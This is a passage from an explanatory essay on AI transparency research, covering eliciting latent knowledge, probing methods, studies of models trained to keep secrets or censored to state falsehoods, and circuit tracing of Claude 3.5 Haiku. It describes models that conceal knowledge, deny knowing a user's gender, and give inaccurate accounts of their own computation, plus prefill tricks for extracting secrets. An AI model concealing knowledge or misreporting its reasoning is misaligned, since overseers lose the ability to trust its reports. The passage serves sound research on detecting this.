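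*Nuances with ascription universality* treats universality as a formal version of transparency or honesty, and raises a difficulty. Suppose a system that deceives its programmers is replaced with a table of the answers it would have given to every question. The answers are just as misleading, but nobody who examines the table will find a hidden belief, because the table does no thinking. Christiano replied that the overseer must match the process that produced the table, which for a neural network is training. On this view, a person could understand every weight in a finished model and still miss something that shaped its answers.

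### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* replaces this general definition with one concrete problem. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that can stop a thief if somebody operates them in the right order. The owner does not know how to do this, so an AI system does it in three steps.

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will record next.
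2. A person, or a model that has learned to imitate the person's ratings, judges how good the predicted video looks.
3. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one with the best rating.

The search rewards plans that look good on camera. One plan might lock the door before the thief arrives. Another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. All of these produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal. The owner could install more cameras, but a more capable system might fool those too.

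However, the predictor can only get the video right if its calculations account for the picture in front of the lens, so the information the owner needs is already somewhere in the predictor. To extract it, developers add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on episodes people can follow, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. They hope it will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI does something nobody can follow.

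### Two reporters with the same loss

Let *b* be the video before the actions *a*, and *v* the video afterwards. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, which encodes what it has worked out about the situation. For a question *q*, a person who has seen everything on camera gives the answer H(*q*, *b*, *a*, *v*). Training adjusts the reporter R to reduce the average of

ℓ( R(*q*, *z*), H(*q*, *b*, *a*, *v*) )

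where ℓ is zero if the two answers agree and positive if they do not. At least two kinds of reporter do well on this measure.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms and answers from the result:

R(*q*, *z*) = answer(*q*, T(*z*))

For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translation T finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The *human simulator* takes only the predicted video *v*(*z*) from the state, and works out what a person would say after watching it:

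R(*q*, *z*) = H(*q*, *b*, *a*, *v*(*z*))

People judge every training episode correctly, so the two formulas give the same answers and both reporters have a loss of zero. The reporters' answers differ only when the video deceives people, and developers have no correct labels for those cases.

| What happens | Video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In training? |
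|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The thief puts a picture in front of the lens and takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If raters get 20 answers out of 10,000 wrong, the human simulator can copy all 20 mistakes and keep its loss at zero, while the direct translator is penalized for answering those questions correctly. In *AI alignment research links*, Karnofsky worried that experiments might not reveal the problem, because a model that gives the answers a judge would give can pass many tests without being truthful when it matters.

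Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a model honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it keeps acting optimally however its environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator.

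The second theorem does not establish how likely this is. It also covers only training methods that treat equally capable models alike, so it may not apply to a method that considers how a model reaches its answers.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

Better labels would help up to a point. A person could operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label the episode using their knowledge of what really happened. AI assistants could teach people new science to help them recognise more kinds of tampering. But a human simulator can still match these labels by imitating a better-informed human. It fails when the vault's AI exploits something that even these people do not understand, such as a physical effect that lets innocent-looking operations corrupt a computer's memory.

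Suppose people replace their own picture of the world with whichever one predicts the videos best. The best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", a problem Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch. In the textbook version, people think about solid objects while the AI thinks about atoms. The researchers worried more about messy cases, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. The announcement *ARC's first technical report* calls learning to map between the two pictures the core difficulty. In the notation above, nobody knows how to find T, and T may be more complicated than the predictor.

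This is a formal version of Cotra's problem of the neuron that no researcher can label. The report makes it easier by asking only for true answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, which it calls narrow elicitation. The model does not have to teach anyone its concepts. For example, an AI that attributes flu to viruses might be questioned by people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI may say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever causes that pattern of illness. If somebody poisoned the guests, it may not say this. An answer can therefore warn people that events did not happen as they assume, even if it uses the wrong vocabulary.

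This safety standard would disappoint a doctor who wanted to learn medicine from the model, because it doesn't require explaining non-human concepts unless they conceal something people would care about. Friedl and colleagues excluded the mismatch between human and model concepts from their proofs by assuming that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

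ARC tested ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible case where it would produce the wrong reporter. One such case, however unusual, is enough to reject the proposal, because the researchers wanted a method that would still work for systems far more capable than any they could test. Both of the following remedies add a penalty to the reporter's loss so that training favors the direct translator even though the two reporters give the same answers.

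The first penalises complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator seems to need only a dictionary. The counterexample is that the dictionary grows with the complexity of the predictor, while the simulator's size depends on people. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In their example, an AI tracks every cell, while people see only rough counts and talk about objects that move across the grid. To translate, the reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. This is easy for an object of five cells, but for an object of a million cells the dictionary entry is enormous, while a description of how people think the object behaves has hardly grown. Beyond some size, the simulator is simpler than the translator, so the penalty favours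 it.

As a second remedy, developers could penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it has to read. The predictor works out events before it generates the video. A translator can therefore answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief took the diamond, while a simulator needs the finished video and would receive a larger penalty.

The breaker describes a careful thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes before the honest reporter.

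ARC also offered prizes for further proposals. *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to one that starts with two situations that look identical on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But an answer can vary with hidden events without being true.

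The researchers were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least understand why it is difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues described their work as clarifying the problem and offered no solution.

### Contrast-consistent search

If imitation of human labels produces the human simulator, one response is to do without the labels. Burns and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), with a method called contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and recorded a language model's activations for both. Then they trained a probe *p* to output a probability for each statement and to minimise

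(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from answering 50% every time. The probe is trained without labels showing which statements are true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still cites the result as evidence that a model often has relevant knowledge before its output reliably expresses it.

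The formula's weakness is that a loss of zero does not show that a probe has identified truth. A probe that is confidently right about every pair has a loss of zero, but so does one that is confidently wrong about every pair. The same is true of a probe for any other property that a statement has and its opposite lacks, such as whether most people believe it, so the method can still produce a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition, and showed experimentally that the method tends to find whichever feature is most prominent. In the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this method and a supervised alternative failed to generalise in very basic ways.

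Mallen and colleagues later trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes in particular contexts, such as whenever the name Bob appeared. According to the summary of their results in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes on the middle layers often found the right answer regardless of the model's output.

### Models trained to hold something back

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word by prompting the model or examining its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by the same group, introduced a harder test with three kinds of secret. One model again hinted at a word, such as "gold". Another followed encoded instructions but would not reveal them. The third gave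 advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knew the user's gender.

In each trial, a smaller language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a variant where the model continued the *user's* side of the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and for gender. When the auditor asked directly about the secret word, almost nothing worked, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

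Tools that read activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which tokens the model favors at that point. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case there is nothing in the activations to find. They also corrected an earlier draft, in which they had trained two of the models without mixing in ordinary conversations. That training left traces of the secret throughout the activations and made the tools look unrealistically good at finding the word.

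Secrets that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods when asked about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to generate questions on 12 sensitive topics, and selected 90 that a Qwen3 model tended to answer inaccurately. They collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to check the replies against. They asked the censored models each question ten times, and counted a fact as revealed if a model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

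The smaller of the two main models revealed 26% of the facts at first, and 73% after further training on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Those examples did not contain the facts, so the model must already have known them. This is good evidence that models people actually use have latent knowledge, and that general honesty training can bring some of it out. But no technique removed all the falsehoods, and some of the improvement may have little to do with honesty. Training on ordinary chat data and filling the prompt with unrelated questions and answers also helped, which suggests that almost any disturbance weakens the censorship. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had worked well on the planted secrets, failed here.

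When the researchers presented a censored model's answer to it as another model's, it could judge whether the answer was true almost as well as the uncensored model could. But when they asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

These models are easier to question than the reporter in the vault. They learned to suppress facts, and an investigator can try to undo that suppression. A human simulator has no suppression to undo, because it never uses the facts to produce its answers. The researchers also knew every secret in advance and could express it in ordinary words. One of the best techniques was to have the model write a comparison between a censored Chinese AI and an "Unbiased AI". This technique chooses which speaker the model simulates, and it is safe to rely on only if somebody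 can check that the chosen speaker is right.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a more systematic version. Developers would train a model on a range of evaluators, from poor to good, and then, in deployment, ask it to behave as though an ideal evaluator were watching. The model would have to extrapolate beyond every evaluator used in training, and in the vault example this is where the translator and the simulator would give different answers.

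### Whether there is a fact about what a model knows

A sceptic may object that a model contains only numbers, and that what it "knows" depends on how people choose to describe them. Christiano accepts part of this. He does not claim that there is a single answer even to what a human really believes, so universality requires an overseer to match every reasonable reading of the model. He admits that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition. His guiding idea is that a reading must not itself supply the knowledge it attributes to the model. With a complicated enough code, one could read a medical textbook into the output of a pocket calculator, but the medical knowledge would come from the code.

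Christiano and colleagues reply that research does not have to wait for a definition, because every known method already fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knows. They see a strong case that a model knows something when the question concerns something concrete, with effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and when the model performs well *because* some feature of its computation tracks that thing. The predictor in the vault meets this standard, since it would have wrongly predicted an empty pedestal if its state had not registered the picture in front of the lens.

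The model that concealed the user's gender meets the standard too. It correctly answered new questions that depended on gender, while the model it was made from did no better than chance. In such cases, "knows" describes a difference in what the system can do, which researchers can test for without settling what belief is.

The reply is less convincing for a language model's knowledge of a subject like medicine. The predictor's loss depends on what happens to the camera, but a language model's loss during its initial training depends on what people write. A fact about a drug affects that loss only through its effect on the text. The model may therefore track only what people say about the drug, in which case a human simulator would report everything the model has learned about it. Where the model's concepts do not match human ones, even the meaning of honesty is unclear. Friedl and colleagues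 leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world.

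## Tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

An investigator can get a fact out of a model without learning how the model computed it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tried to trace the computation itself, and in March 2025 it published two long papers on this work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. They are probably the fullest attempt yet at transparency by inspection, and they describe openly how much of the model remains unexplained.

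### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Each layer of a language model ends by computing *h* + W₂ · f(W₁ · *h*), where *h* is a list of numbers and the entries of f(W₁ · *h*) are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. If the sum is positive, the neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers (a column of W₂) to *h*, scaled by that sum. So a researcher can study both which texts activate a neuron and what the neuron adds to *h* when it is active.

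Most researchers moved away from interpreting networks by labeling individual neurons because so many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, in which case it cannot give each concept a neuron of its own. It can instead represent each concept as a direction across many neurons and let the directions overlap. For example, suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three concepts:

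A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check whether A is present, a later layer multiplies the stored pair by A's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. If only A is present, the result is 1. If only B or only C is present, the result is −0.5, which becomes zero. The same check works for B and C, so the network can recover all three concepts even though neither number in the pair stands for any one of them. But if all three occur together, they cancel out and the network loses them. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely appear together, such as cats and cars in a close-up photograph. Anthropic's interpretability research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists a 2022 study of models small enough for the researchers to work out fully how superposition arises.

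Anthropic also tried to reduce the mixing by changing the architecture. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, a different choice of f raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, but it may have made other features harder to find. The approach that became popular was to leave the model unchanged and train a second network to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, rebuilds the activations at one point in a model as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the example above, its dictionary would contain A, B and C, and it would indicate which was active. Sparse autoencoders later disappointed researchers in some practical uses. A more basic drawback for tracing a computation is that they describe what the activations at one point represent, but not how the model computed them.

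### A second model that stands in for the first

Anthropic replaces the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict the output of each layer's neurons from their input. Its features then do the neurons' part of the calculation. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Without these cross-layer contributions, a concept that persists through ten layers might appear in the results as ten separate features.

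If *h*ₖ is the token's list of numbers at layer k, the activations of the features at that layer are

aₖ = g(Eₖ · *h*ₖ)

where Eₖ is a table of weights and g sets values below a threshold to zero. The prediction for the layer's output is a sum of contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₖ = D₁ₖ · a₁ + D₂ₖ · a₂ + … + Dₖₖ · aₖ

The true output, yₖ, is the W₂ · f(W₁ · *h*) of the original model. Training minimises

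Σ |ŷₖ − yₖ|² + λ Σ tanh(c · dᵢ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over the layers and penalises wrong predictions. The second runs over the features, where aᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ measures the size of its contributions, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mostly limits how many features are active at once.

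The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about a hundred were typically active at each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Ameisen and colleagues tested such a replacement on a smaller, 18-layer model. When they substituted the transcoder for the neurons, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the two disagree too often for researchers to draw conclusions about the original from the replacement without corrections.

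The researchers make a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between its activations and the transcoder's predictions, and add that difference to the copy as "error nodes". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original because it was built to, so the match does not show that the two reach the output in the same way.

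### Drawing and testing a graph

With those parts held fixed, the influence of one active feature on another is the activation of the first multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature's total input is the sum of all the influences on it. In an invented example, a feature for Texas receives 3 from a feature for Dallas, 1 from a feature for the word "state" and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4.5, and two thirds of that comes from the Dallas feature.

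Researchers calculate these influences for every pair of connected nodes, from the tokens of the prompt to the possible next tokens, to produce an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes and connections that contribute least to the answer. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may still remain, so people group features with related meanings by hand and draw a diagram of the groups.

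The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the diagram. They label and group the features beforehand, which prevents them from adjusting their explanation to fit the results.

Some of the agreement in these tests is very weak evidence for the graph. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output.

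### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone does not show whether the model worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or had memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin". A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route.

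When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and hardly changed the Texas features. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

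The most convincing test replaced Texas with California inside the model. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital. The researchers also substituted places that are not US states, which required stronger interventions, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

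This is good evidence about one sentence. The circuit is not very surprising, though, since a programmer in 2006 could have written it as capital(state(Dallas)). It would probably not count towards Yudkowsky's forecasting question, which requires an internal pattern whose meaning was new.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the second example, Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59. The graph shows that it uses two parallel routes, rather than recalling a memorised answer or following the method taught in schools.

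1. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other works out the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. Among numbers that end in 5, the one closest to 92 is 95.

Neither route carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. The step that finds the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5, works like an entry in a memorised table. To see what such features respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, regardless of their tens digits.

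The feature is also active in texts that contain no sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a list of academic references, the feature was active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as the substituted sum would. The feature is therefore probably not an artifact of the plotting.

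The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They drew the graph again for this conversation and found the same parallel routes.

Haiku learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors in predicting text, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain addition. Nothing in training requires the explanation to describe the calculation, so the mismatch need not involve deception. The reply resembles what the human simulator in the vault example would say, because a person would find it right but it was produced without drawing on the process it is supposed to describe. The reply could be defended as a justification of the answer, since the school method does give 95, but it is inaccurate as a report of how Haiku works.

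Inspecting a model's computation and asking the model about it are therefore separate ways of getting information. A model can describe its computation wrongly without intending to deceive, and it may be unable to describe it correctly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that language models keep a limited set of internal representations that they can put into words, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the addition routes belong to the automatic part, training Haiku to be honest would not by itself enable it to describe them. One sum cannot show how often explanations go wrong in this way, so that question needs studies of self-report.

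### How much of the model the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. In one case, Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model did not plan the rhyme or the transcoder did not capture the plan.

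One reason is that error nodes have no incoming connections, so the explanation stops where much of an answer depends on them. Another is that the method takes attention patterns as given, so it can follow information from one token to another but cannot explain why the model moved it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns using features, along with a small demonstration of how transcoders can go wrong.

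The work is also slow. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, reports that it takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph explains one output token, so at three hours per graph, a 400-token answer would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks. Automation could reduce this, but a faster method would still need to deal with the prompts that yield nothing. In Hubinger's terms, this is best-case transparency. It can establish that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that it is absent.

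### The return to neurons

Much of this trouble comes from using a replacement model, which was needed because neurons were thought to be unreadable. That was not entirely true even in March 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues noted that neurons become easier to interpret the more strongly they are active, and that people could build useful graphs from neurons instead of transcoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, Arora and Wu of Transluce, an AI research laboratory, and their colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with the neurons of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and got similar results without training a replacement model.

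The argument became public in October 2026, when Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, claimed that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit like it.

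He offers a different account of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, which is that a neuron comes to respond to more and more related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters in sequence. Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated inputs. He also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broad categories, such as cars in general, while the larger networks had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room, because the small networks should then have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

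Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In newer models like this one, a neuron multiplies two totals, so its activation can be negative as well as positive. Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model.

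The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to judge whether these all count as one job. If a neuron's positive and negative poles do different things, counting them separately also makes the network look tidier than counting whole neurons would.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, gave more systematic evidence from another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the activating passages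 were compared with random text, and a description that mentions Colorado will easily separate passages about Colorado from passages about anything else.

A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions are therefore informative but incomplete. The team also accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

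Results from a single model are limited evidence for a claim about neural networks in general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, and that number matters more than the share to someone tracing a circuit.

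Anthropic's return to studying neurons supports part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

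Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. The neurons need no training or labelled data, which helps when an auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of leading models that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found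 the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. The companion paper, which appeared after these comments, takes some of the force out of Potts's complaint but does not weaken Hilton's or Nanda's assessment. If neurons are good enough to work with, researchers can do without the stand-in and its error nodes, but they still have to explain attention and assemble millions of labelled parts into an account of what the model does.

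### Whether labels amount to understanding

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of parts with a recognisable function. Hilton's is a guess at how much of the whole anyone can explain, and it is hard to say what it is a percentage of.

In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a set of tiny models trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that his team believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The team tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters and failed. Goodfire's Qwen model has 35 billion. Full understanding is a demanding standard, and a safety team may not need it. But if specialists can't explain a model with a few hundred parameters, even when they can see every one, then a list of labels for a large model falls short of explaining it.

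The addition circuit shows that a list of labelled features can leave out parts of the computation. The feature for sums of a 6 and a 9 has a very clear label, but Lindsey and colleagues still do not know how Haiku detects that a journal reference calls for addition, or how it selects the two numbers to add. The earlier objection about stripe filters that together form a search algorithm applies to labelled features too.

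Labels also depend on the texts researchers use to find them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to Goodfire's work for this reason, and points out that the field set out to anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description that fits a neuron's activations on ordinary web pages may not fit its activations in the unusual situation a safety team is worried about.

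The hardest case is a concept that people do not have. Researchers could recognise the addition feature in a table of astronomical measurements because they already knew how to add. Someone who couldn't add would have seen a feature active on star tables, price lists and academic references, and would probably have called it polysemantic. The same may happen to the neuron in Cotra's example about drug side effects. A labeller might discard it as a mixture, or might call it "symptoms of fatigue" because most of the examples mention fatigue. The misleading label is worse because it looks like a successful interpretation. Neither Cammarata's 90% nor the 1% from Anthropic's study rules out this mistake. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' contributions with the J-lens, a tool Gurnee and colleagues designed to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. This tool would probably miss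 a contribution that no word fits.

Simulation can partly check whether a label is only the nearest familiar word. If it is, predictions based on the label should fail in a consistent pattern. The 27% of the damage that Goodfire's descriptions did not repair is a reasonable place to look for such a pattern. Much of that shortfall may just reflect careless descriptions, but some could come from concepts that neither the agents nor the people who built them know how to describe.

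The neuron for cats and cars may be a small example of this. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape they share. If so, researchers spent years treating one concept as two because they had words for cats and cars and had not thought to look for the V. The V is easy to see once someone points it out, but a regularity spread across thousands of medical records would take longer to learn, and a researcher would first have to suspect it was there.

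## A language model built to be readable

Transparency by architecture aims for a model whose workings people can follow as soon as training ends, whereas Goodfire and Anthropic study networks that nobody designed to be readable. OpenAI tried the architectural approach in November 2025 by training language models in which almost every weight is zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, expected the computations in a network with few connections to be simple and separate. They could draw some of its circuits in full, down to single weights.

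### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The argument for building a readable model is older than chatbots. Rudin objected that an explanation of a black box is only a second model, and added that if the two always agreed, nobody would need the black box. So for decisions such as bail and parole, Rudin wanted developers to use a model that people can read instead of a black box.

Rudin argued that a readable model can be as accurate as an unreadable one when the data come as a table of meaningful variables, although many developers assume otherwise. For example, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. A general reason to expect such results is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

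Rudin's main point still applies to language models, even though language doesn't come as a short table of meaningful variables and a model made of three rules can't write an essay. Anthropic's circuit diagrams describe a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a model that was itself readable could be studied directly.

### Training with few connections

OpenAI's sparse models have nearly the same design as GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, and learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the weights farthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights out of (0.9, −0.02, 0.3, −1.1), the result is (0.9, 0, 0, −1.1). The share it keeps falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program still calculates an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero can return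 if a later step makes it large enough.

In an ordinary dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In these models it has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers. Spreading a concept across many of the numbers, or channels, in a token's list *h* uses up these limited connections, because each extra channel needs its own connections to write and read it. Training therefore tends to put each concept in one channel or a few.

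### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They gave every node, such as a neuron or a channel that a component reads, a switch *m* that is either 1 or 0. The node's activation *a* then becomes

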